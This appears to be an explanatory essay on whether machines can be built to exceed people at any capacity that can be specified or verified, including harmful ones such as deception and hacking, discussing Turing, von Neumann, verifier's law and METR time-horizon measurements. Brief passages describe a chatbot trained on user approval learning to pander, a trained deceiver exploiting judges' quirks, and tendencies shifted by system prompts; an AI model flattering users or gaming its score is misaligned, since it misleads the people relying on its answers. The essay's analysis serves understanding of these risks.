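# Machines That Exceed Human Capacities, and Whether Harmful Capacities Can Be Defined and Optimised

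## The two arguments and the terms they use

Chess is the usual example of a skill at which machines have overtaken people. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in a six-game match, and no human player now has a realistic chance against the best programs. Few people find this frightening, because a chess program can act against its opponent only by making moves in the game.

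Deceiving people and breaking into computers resemble chess in that some attempts succeed, others fail, and an observer can often tell which. If a way of telling won games from lost ones helped engineers build a machine that beats every person at chess, then a way of telling successful deceptions from failed ones might help them build a machine that deceives better than any person. Unlike a win at chess, a successful deception or break-in harms someone who never agreed to take part. Such machines are no longer a remote possibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols, and that some can increasingly carry out cyberattacks on their own.

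The worry rests on two arguments. The first is that engineers can build a machine that exceeds people at any capacity someone can specify. It comes from replies to sceptics, one attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann and another by Alan Turing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The second argument applies the same claim to harmful capacities.

### The arguments step by step

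The first argument runs:

1. Some human capacities have a specification, which is a description exact enough to tell success from failure.
2. Where a capacity has a specification, somebody can score attempts at it.
3. Where attempts have scores, engineers can build a machine and keep improving its score, and the human level is no ceiling.
4. So engineers can build a machine that exceeds people at any human capacity that has a specification.

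The second argument runs:

1. Some capacities for harm, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers, have specifications of the same kind.
2. The first argument holds for every capacity with a specification, whatever the exercise of that capacity does to people.
3. So engineers can build machines that exceed people at harming.

The first argument depends mostly on step 3. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI, supports this step by noting that once AI systems have matched people at a task, they have often gone on to surpass the most talented. It finds "no principled reason" why the human peak should be the highest level possible. But it also warns against reading too much into the famous successes, since researchers often pick a task because it is tractable. Chess may be an unusually easy case, and a list of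 such cases would then be weak evidence about capacities that nobody has managed to turn into a game with a score.

The only new premise in the second argument is its first. So anyone who accepts the first argument without exceptions but rejects the second must hold that harm is difficult to specify in some way that chess is not.

In this form the second argument is a reconstruction. No known text sets it out step by step, although *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* comes close when it extends its claim about the human peak to other tasks, "whether benign or potentially harmful". Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the report, spoke more bluntly of "superhuman hacking, surveillance, persuasion" in the University of Cambridge's announcement of it. Others may have had the idea earlier. The report bases its claim on the record of AI systems, whereas the reconstruction relies on what a specification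 makes possible.

A machine that exceeds people at harming is a threat to them only if someone or something is disposed to use that capacity, has the means to act, and faces weak defences. People who hear the second argument tend to infer the threat from the capacity alone, which does not follow from the argument's earlier steps. The conclusion may be true of many machines, but it needs its own evidence.

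### How engineers build a machine to a score

In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers, who had no computer to hand, built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each box stood for one layout of the board and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. On the machine's turn, the operator found the box for the current layout, drew a bead at random and made the move its colour stood for. He scored the machine at the end of the game. After a win, he put each drawn bead back in its box with three more of the same colour, and after a draw, with one more. After a loss, he left the drawn beads out.

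Suppose a box holds twelve beads, four for each of three moves, so each move has a one-in-three chance. The operator draws red and the machine wins. The box now holds seven red beads out of fifteen, and the chance of red next time is 47%. Had the machine lost, the box would hold three red beads out of eleven, a chance of 27%. A single game can make a poor move more likely, since poor moves sometimes win when the opponent blunders. Over hundreds of games, the luck mostly evens out and the better moves replace the worse ones.

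The matchboxes show the whole scheme on a small scale. The objective is the quantity that the builder wants to make as large as possible. Each attempt earns a score, which researchers call the reward when the machine learns by trial and error. The machine makes many attempts, and after each one somebody or something adjusts it towards higher scores. In a modern system, parameters replace the beads. These are the internal numbers that determine how the program responds. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* describes the same cycle for a program that recognises faces or plays a video game: each result leads to tiny adjustments of the parameters, and over trillions of machine cycles the program can match or, in some cases, exceed people.

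Michie only had to recognise a won game, and did not need to know how to play well. If he had added beads after losses and withheld them after wins, the same boxes would have become steadily better at losing. The main reason to take the second argument's second premise seriously is that this method of improvement works on whatever the score rewards.

It also works only on what the score rewards, and the score may be only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the builder cares about. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 statement, gives the example of a chatbot trained to say things users approve of, which learns to pander to each user's opinions. Someone trying to build a master deceiver could have the same problem. The machine might reach the top score by exploiting a quirk of the judges, but fail to fool anyone outside the laboratory.

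### Specifying and measuring a capacity

A capacity, which AI researchers mostly call a capability, is an ability to produce a kind of result across a stated range of conditions. Turing's paper contains an early, rough specification of deception. It replaces the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

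Under this specification, the deceiver succeeds when the interrogator names the wrong player, whatever method the deceiver uses. Turing thought the machine's best strategy was probably to give the answers a man would naturally give, but a machine that misled the interrogator in some other way would score just as well.

A verifier is a procedure that checks or scores a proposed result. In the parlour game, anyone who knows the true identities can count the wrong verdicts. In chess, the rules determine the result. When the task is to break into a test computer, a short program can check whether the intruder has read out a file that the computer's defences were meant to protect. The three verifiers differ a good deal in reliability and in the effort they require. A chess program can check millions of its own games without help, while the parlour game needs a new human judgement every time.

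Turing's comparison of the machine with the man supplies a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. He also expected that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of the right answer after five minutes. This is a different threshold, because a machine could meet it and still deceive interrogators less often than the man does, or both could miss it. A claim that a machine "exceeds people" is definite only if it specifies the people and the conditions.

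A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions one that grades software tasks by how long they take a human professional, from seconds to hours. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. The consensus also reports consistent gaps between what AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps, appear able to do on benchmarks and what they do reliably in ordinary use. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is said to measure.

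The philosophers Harding and Sharadin say that a system has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tries". Both *Just aware enough* (2026) and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) take up this definition. Under it, a single lucky guess at a password does not show a capability, while a system that never attempts a break-in may still be capable of one, because a system can have a competence without displaying it. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a system would do if it tried without first getting it to try.

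### Capacity and propensity

A propensity is a tendency to use a capacity or to behave in a certain way. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. For example, a system might communicate with great skill but have little tendency to manipulate. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that such a system is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, but not because it lacks skill.

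They also give the two notions different mathematics. For capacity they take a standard model from psychological testing, in which the chance of success at a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's level of capacity, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between θ and b. That chance is one half when θ equals b and rises towards 1 as θ increases, so more capacity never makes success less likely.

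Propensities behave differently, because both too little and too much can spoil a result. Each task therefore gets a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

In this formula θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that its peak, midway between the limits, is 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the even chance of $30 is best. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and a timid one takes the certain $10. On a scale of risk aversion, the chance of a good choice drops to about half at −3 on the reckless side and +1 on the timid side. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that the tendency can never be too strong, the second formula becomes the first.

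It makes sense to say that a machine exceeds people in a capacity, because a capacity has a scale on which more is better. A machine that exceeded people in risk aversion would only be more timid. Both arguments are therefore about capacities, and both leave open what a machine would tend to do with a given capacity.

When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of language models (programs that produce text), estimates of capacity and propensity together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies they measured were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and willingness to make claims about things the model knows nothing about. The result is decent evidence for distinguishing capacity from propensity, but these tendencies are mild, so it is very little evidence about harmful ones. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*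 describes how an experimenter can shift tendencies like these with system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. If harmful tendencies shift as easily, whether a model that behaves well in a test continues to do so depends partly on who writes its later instructions.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether anyone could build a machine that exceeds people at harming depends largely on what "could" means. Turing asked whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well" in his game, not whether the computers of his day would. If "could" is read that way, the first argument would hold even if such a machine were two centuries away. Anybody who takes the second argument as a warning about the next few years needs a stronger reading of "could", along with evidence about present methods and costs.

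Whether a machine exceeds people is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. The chess program outplays everyone without harming anyone. A machine can also be dangerous without exceeding people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a narrow capability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may add up to effective action. Brundage similarly warned of capabilities that fall short of the human level but are far more scalable than human labour. For example, spear phishing, or fraud by messages tailored to one victim, takes skilled work to do well by hand. A program that writes worse messages than the best fraudster could still reach vastly more people. So refuting the second argument would not show that machines are safe.

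*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists groups that might want to build a harmful machine, including militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and, somewhat mischievously, AI safety researchers who need to justify their funding. The list suggests who might have a motive, but the paper doesn't estimate how many would try or how far they would get. Malice may not be the usual reason such machines get built. Many useful systems are dual use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that searches software for weaknesses helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them, and a company may build one with good intentions.

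Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) ranks AI made malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous kind, because its designer can include every other kind of fault. It concedes that such a system may be hard to tell from a slightly more effective military weapon. A defence ministry could openly commission a machine to exceed people at some form of harm and still deny any malevolence.

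## Whether a machine can be built for any capacity that can be specified

At a 1948 talk on computers in Princeton, an audience member suggested to John von Neumann that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann answered with the boldest form of the first argument, saying that if the sceptic would tell him "precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could "always make a machine which will do just that".

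The story comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who attended the talk and described it 55 years later in *Probability Theory* (2003). No second witness seems to be on record, so the exact words depend on his memory, and versions online differ by a word or two. The idea itself is better documented, because von Neumann set out a more careful version of it in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he read at a symposium in Pasadena, California, on 20 September 1948.

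Jaynes takes the reply to mean that the only operations a machine cannot perform are those that nobody can describe in detail and those that would take infinitely many steps. He answers doubts based on theorems about the limits of logic by pointing to the human brain, which does think. This answer works only if the brain is itself a machine in the relevant sense. Even then, it shows only that a machine could equal a person, while the first argument requires a machine that does better.

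### What a complete description makes possible

The Pasadena paper relies on a theorem about simplified nerve cells. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treats a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or does not. In von Neumann's account, each unit has excitatory inputs, inhibitory inputs and a threshold of one or two. It fires when it receives at least that many excitatory signals at once and no inhibitory signal.

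Suppose an engineer wants a network that fires when exactly one of two signals, A and B, is present. One unit takes A as an excitatory input and B as an inhibitory input, so it fires for A alone. A second unit has these roles reversed, so it fires for B alone. A third unit, with a threshold of one, receives the outputs of the first two and fires if either fires. To design the network, the engineer needs only a table of the four possible cases and the right response to each. The same method works for any finite table, given enough units.

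Von Neumann concluded that a finite network can realise anything that people can put "completely and unambiguously" into words. McCulloch and Pitts claimed this only for logical expressions "satisfying certain conditions".

However, the number of rows in such a table doubles with each added yes-or-no signal. Jaynes calculates that five signals have 32 possible combinations, and that there are 4,294,967,296 ways to assign a yes-or-no response to every combination. With 100 signals, the table would have about 10³⁰ rows. Much smaller networks exist for many behaviours, but the theorem does not guarantee a network small enough to build.

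Von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata* leaves open whether the network would fit within a practical size and whether people can put every existing kind of behaviour into words. His example of the second problem is the ability to see that two shapes are alike. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides, but the description grows longer and its limits less clear when it must also cover triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outline, and triangles that are only suggested by shading. Triangles are also a tiny part of visual analogy in general. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of visual analogy might be the wiring of the visual brain itself, which would leave an engineer no simpler specification to work from. He thought the theorem was of no further use at this level.

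He also complained that formal logic ignores how many steps a result takes. By his estimate, a fast computer might perform 10¹² operations on one problem, while a telephone relay that failed once in 10⁹ operations counted as excellent. A machine made of such relays would make about a thousand errors on that problem. He gave the confident reply in Princeton and expressed his doubts in Pasadena in the same year, so people who quote only the reply credit him with a much stronger claim than he was willing to defend in writing.

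### Turing's answer to the list of things machines cannot do

Two years later, Turing addressed the same kind of sceptic under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The sceptic grants that machines can do everything shown so far but insists that no machine will ever do X. Turing listed candidates for X, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, making someone fall in love with it, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

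Turing did not promise to build any of these. He observed that people seldom support their claims about what machines can't do, and he guessed that they generalise from the machines they have seen. A person sees thousands of machines, all of them ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing thought this was a poor sample, and he attributed many of the limitations to the very small storage of those machines. For instance, he thought that complaining that a machine shows little variety of behaviour was just a way of saying that it can't store much.

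Turing answered some of the items individually. He said that a machine that had to pass for a person could make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. He called any attempt to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream "idiotic", but conceded that the inability might matter indirectly, by making friendship between people and machines harder.

This argument is weaker than von Neumann's reply and easier to defend. It shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic and leaves open whether every X can be achieved. It also shows how much the items differ. "Fall in love" has no agreed test, and a machine that behaved like a lover would not convince the sceptic. "Make some one fall in love with it" has at least a rough test, because the other person can report the result. The first argument requires the machine to do only the second of these, since a sceptic who names the first has not yet given a specification.

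### Giving a procedure and giving a test

Specifying a capacity can mean giving a procedure that will succeed if followed, or a test for whether a result is a success.

If "specify" means giving a procedure, the first argument is nearly trivial. A computer is a device for carrying out procedures, so anyone who has the procedure already has most of the machine. Von Neumann's complete description is a specification in this sense too, because it contains the right response to every situation. Sceptics can accept the claim in this sense, as Ada Lovelace did in an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Turing quotes her remark that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant this as a limit on the machine. If people must know how to do something before they can order a machine to do it, machines will do little that people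 cannot.

If "specify" means giving a test, the claim is substantive, because the builders may have no idea how to pass the test. Turing meant his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they arrived at it by experiment. He also rejected the assumption that whoever knows the rules knows everything that follows from them. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

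Sorting a list of numbers shows how much the two senses differ. A test for success is easy to write. The result must contain the same numbers as the original list, and none may be smaller than the one before it. The test doesn't include a method for sorting, but a programmer could still build a machine from it by having the machine try every possible order until one passes. With 20 numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years to try them all. With 25 numbers it would need about 490 million years.

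In principle, a test is enough to build a machine for any task where a program can check the answers and some finite answer is right. In practice, the machine may take too long to be useful. Marvin Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can’t*, made the same point about random trial, which can eventually do anything but may take "a million billion trillion years". He thought the important advance was between random trial and exact instructions. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its current state with its goal and picked a method suited to the difference. Its programmers told it what sorts of things to try without knowing which would work.

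Minsky compared such programs to someone climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards, who may end up on a minor peak and never find the mountain. He added that nobody had found, or expected to find, a completely general way to pick the best method. Whether the first argument holds in its interesting sense therefore depends on how good the available search methods are and how much the test helps them.

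### The machine-learning form of the argument

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, restated the argument in November 2025 to cover programs that learn. He distinguishes Software 1.0, which people write by hand, from Software 2.0, for which they choose an objective and let a training method search for a neural network that does well on it. In a post reproduced by the site MarketNews, he wrote that Software 1.0 easily automates "what you can specify" and Software 2.0 "what you can verify".

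Here "specify" means giving a procedure. But in the passage of the same post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Karpathy describes the newer method as "specifying objectives", which means giving a test. His meaning is clear in context, but even a careful writer can easily shift between the two senses, and an argument that switches from one to the other will look stronger than it is.

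According to Karpathy, how far an AI system can practise a task depends on three conditions. The task must be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Chess meets all three conditions, but negotiating a treaty is not resettable, because the other side remembers earlier offers.

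The AI researcher Jason Wei makes this claim most explicitly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and verifying every statement in an essay can be harder than writing it. From this he derives what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

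"Proportional" is loose talk, since nobody has a unit for verifiability. Wei does break it into five conditions, though:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can undergo checking at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions to a single problem can be ranked from worse to better, instead of simply passing or failing.

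He explains the law by arguing that a neural network learns most when it can take many small steps, each with plenty of information about which way to go. Slow checking reduces the number of steps, and noisy checking makes them worse. He thinks a pass-or-fail result is less of an obstacle than it looks, because averaging over many problems gives a graded score.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Any proposed arrangement is easy to check and to compare with another. It does not matter whether the system could solve other problems, because one good answer to an open question is valuable in itself. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

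People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei gives the examples of answer keys for competition mathematics and test cases for programs.

Verifier's law is narrower than the first argument, which requires only a score. Wei and Karpathy both add that the score must be easy to obtain, quick and plentiful. A capacity can be specified exactly and still meet none of these conditions.

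### Where the claim fails, and where it only slows down

Turing proved in the 1930s that some precisely specified problems can't be solved by any machine in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when run on its own text. D then runs for ever if H's result is that the program stops, and stops if H's result is that it doesn't. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H can't exist.

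The halting problem is a precisely specified task that no machine can do, so it refutes von Neumann's reply if he meant it without limits. He can hardly have meant that, since he discusses Turing's work on computing machines in the *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The first argument still holds because it is about human capacities, and nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either. Turing himself replied that critics had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of such limits. Programmers can often judge correctly whether ordinary programs will stop, but that is a lesser skill, and machines can compete at it.

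The halting problem does expose a gap in the argument's second step, which holds that if a capacity can be specified, somebody can score attempts at it. Running a program for long enough will confirm a correct answer of "it stops", but no amount of waiting will confirm "it never stops", and no general method can do so for every program that never stops. So a specification can determine which answers are right without giving anyone a way to check them.

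Noughts and crosses is a simpler counterexample, and it does refute the first argument as it stands. A player who makes no mistakes never loses, and plenty of people have learned to play this way. A machine can match them at not losing but cannot do better. It might still beat careless opponents more often by setting more traps, but that is a different capacity, scored differently. The conclusion must therefore be limited to capacities at which people fall short of the best possible result. This limit weakens the argument very little, because people are far from perfect at most things that anyone worries about.

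Tasks whose results take years to check pose a more practical problem. Wei's example is a new diet, such as "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose one in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Michie's matchboxes needed hundreds of games to learn noughts and crosses. If each game had lasted five years, 300 consecutive games would have taken 1,500 years. Researchers could test many diets at once, but a learner improves by changing its next attempt based on the last, and a forty-year career allows only eight five-year rounds.

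Researchers can work around slow feedback by using an early sign such as blood pressure, which is a proxy with the usual risks, or by training a system on records of what people ate in the past. Slow feedback also handicaps people. A nutritionist gets no more rounds of feedback than the machine does, so the human level may be fairly low and a machine might pass it without much practice, though nobody could quickly show that it had.

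A different problem arises when human approval is itself the standard. Wei's conditions apply to the three tasks roughly as follows. The first column is his own assessment, and the others extend his conditions to tasks he does not score this way.

| Condition | Packing hexagons | A lifelong diet | A funny joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | Mostly | No, audiences differ |
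| Quick to check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers | Only with many listeners |
| Verdict tracks quality | Yes | Poorly, since people's lives differ | Depends on whose laughter counts |
| Graded results | Yes | Yes | Yes, by ratings |

Approval can be a good specification when it is the goal itself and the judges are named. A machine that makes a given audience laugh more than any comedian does is funnier to that audience, whatever critics think of its methods. But a student's approval of an explanation is only evidence that the explanation is correct, so a machine trained on that approval may end up pandering, like the chatbot in the *Singapore Consensus*.

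The limit is then the supply of judgements, which engineers have ways to increase. They can train another program to predict what the judges would say, which is faster but adds errors. Or they can measure something that people already do. In the post that MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy lists "amount of time spent watching videos" next to mathematics and code as something at which AI might surpass the top experts. Millions of viewers provide the data for that score just by watching.

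Some judges may also care who made a work. Turing noticed that when someone explains how a machine could do one of the feats on his list, listeners tend to find the method "rather base" and are no longer impressed. If an audience will accept a love letter only from a person, no machine can meet its standard, however well it writes. This is a real limit, but it comes from a condition on the author, not on the quality of the writing.

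### Whether solved benchmarks support the law

Wei cites the history of benchmarks as evidence. He writes that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that did not meet them would struggle to become popular.

This remark weakens the evidence more than he acknowledges. According to the law, AI should improve faster on tasks that are easy to check than on tasks that are hard to check, but benchmarks can supply evidence only about the easy ones. If researchers rarely build benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, a long list of solved benchmarks would look much the same whether the law were true or false.

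The second half of the law, that AI will solve every task that is possible and easy to check, holds up somewhat better, because benchmarks are the right sort of task to test it on. But the bias towards tractable tasks, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned of, applies here too. The law's wording also makes it hard to disprove, because if a task stays unsolved, a defender can reply that it was impossible or that AI will solve it later. The forecast of "the next few years" for problems that meet all five conditions is most worth watching, because it is the part that could turn out plainly wrong.

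*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the website LessWrong, tests successive language models on reproducing an experiment, a task that would have seemed a poor fit for the law. When the attempts are graded only as right or wrong, almost all fail until GPT-5, and the ability seems to appear suddenly. Counting how many of the 14 requirements each attempt meets shows improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards, so the progress was measurable three years before the right-or-wrong grade changed.

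The essay argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuited to training by automatic reward, because the attempts were so bad that a verifier could barely distinguish between them. On this view, the problem was the quality of the attempts, and the same may prove true of some tasks now classed as hard to verify. This also qualifies Wei's point about averages, because when every attempt at every problem fails, the average is zero and the learner has nothing to learn from until somebody breaks the task into parts. However, this is only one task, and it had a list of 14 requirements, which few people could write for a wise decision.

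To test the law fairly, researchers would need tasks that are expensive to check, and would pay experts to grade a modest number of attempts each year. The grades would be too few to train on but enough to measure progress, which researchers could then compare with progress on tasks that a program can check for free. Karpathy thinks creative and strategic work lags behind, as does work that combines real-world knowledge with common sense. This fits the law, but it is one observer's impression from November 2025.

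Any such comparison would also have to allow for how much effort has gone into developing each capacity. According to an AI-written summary of an interview with Karpathy, which he published in April 2026 and MarketNews reposted, a system's strengths depend on both what is verifiable and what laboratories choose to emphasise in training. The summary's rough formula multiplies the two. If that is right, a capacity can be easy to check and still remain below the human level because nobody has bothered to develop it, as Turing expected of the ability to enjoy strawberries and cream. AI systems are getting better at writing code quickly, partly because programs can test code and partly because companies will pay for it, but the record so far does not show how much each cause contributes.

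*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a whole supply chain of companies that build practice environments for AI systems, such as one for navigating a web browser and another for writing financial models in Excel. This is a literal example of the first argument, since the companies turn one specified skill after another into something a machine can practise. The argument is that a machine can be built for each capacity, which doesn't imply that one machine could have them all.

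The essay questions this method, arguing that all this advance training is pointless if systems will soon learn on the job as people do. People learn a great deal at work without anyone scoring each attempt. Machines that learned this way could come to exceed people at tasks for which nobody has written a test. The lack of a good verifier would then be much weaker evidence that a capacity is out of their reach.

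## What it means for a machine to exceed a human capacity

In late 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the language model Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 4 hours and 49 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the task length fell to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Neither figure is enough to establish whether the model exceeds people at software work. Such a claim must specify which people the machine has to beat, how reliably it has to succeed, how much time and money it may use, and what tools each side may use.

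### How reliably

METR gives the same tasks to people and to models, and rates each task by how long the people took. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The curve has the same shape as the one that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capacity, with the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty:

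P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | Implied chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

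The model fails a fair number of tasks shorter than five hours and completes a fair number of longer ones, so five hours is not a sharp limit. The horizon measures how long the work would take a person. METR (2026) stresses in a January note on the method's limits that this is not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The horizon of about seven seconds that the formula gives at 99% success is an artefact. According to METR's note, measuring a 99% horizon would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Even the 80% figure is less reliable than it looks, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit high and middling success rates separately.

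The choice of threshold can change which machine looks better. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same period, had a much shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5, at 2 hours 53 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. The difference at 80% is too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in these estimates. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

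Later in January, METR (2026) measured the model again with 228 tasks instead of 170. The new estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. The same revision raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, by 55%, although GPT-5 itself had not changed.

The reliability a user needs depends on the job. According to METR's note, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Where failures are obvious and have minor consequences, a lower rate can be enough. Five independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate have a 97% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are seldom independent, since a model that lacks the necessary knowledge will lack it on every attempt.

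### Which people

METR's human testers were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would be faster. If Opus 4.5 were measured against engineers who took half as long on every task, its horizon would be about 2 hours 25 minutes instead of 4 hours 49 minutes, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

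The human times also depend on the kind of average used. If one person completes a task in an hour and another in four, the ordinary average is two and a half hours, but the geometric mean, which METR uses, is two. METR estimates that the ordinary average would lengthen its human times by about 25%. It also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, on the grounds that they often failed for irrelevant reasons. A model's 50% success rate therefore does not mean that it succeeds half as often as people do, because people may themselves succeed well below 100% of the time. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

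Comparing a machine with a group raises the standard further. If five people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 83%. A machine with a 60% chance is more likely to solve it than any one of them, but less likely than the group. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve collaboration. Even a machine with a time horizon of months might therefore not match a team on a project of that length.

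### At what cost

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test with long tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of the tasks at an average cost of $51.41 per task, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second, completing 10.9% at $16.29 per task. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $428 per completed task for Opus 5.5 and $149 for Carbon.

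But someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. Suppose an expert takes an hour to check each attempt, at $100 an hour. The cost per completed task then rises to about $1,260 for Opus 5.5 and $1,070 for Carbon. An expert who could do the job unaided in eight hours would charge $800, less than the cost of using either machine. The machines would be much cheaper than the expert if checking cost little.

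Machines that people find useful can still be expensive to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. Over 250 working days, the median would come to $600,000 a year, on top of the researcher's salary. These researchers work with the agents, so the relevant comparison is between a person with the agents and the same person without them.

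### With what tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes back its moves and manages what it keeps in view. The model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory.

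The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is sensible for comparing one company's model with another's. It's less clear which score to compare with people. Human players have working memory, so it's fair to give a model software that does something similar, but not software that contains hints about the games. The human standard is also ambiguous, because the foundation's statement that people solve all the games doesn't necessarily mean that any one person does.

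Smaller changes to the test set-up also affect results. When METR ran the same tasks on older and newer testing software, the OpenAI model o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the older software and 78 minutes on the newer. Of the five models compared, o3 and one other did significantly better on the older software.

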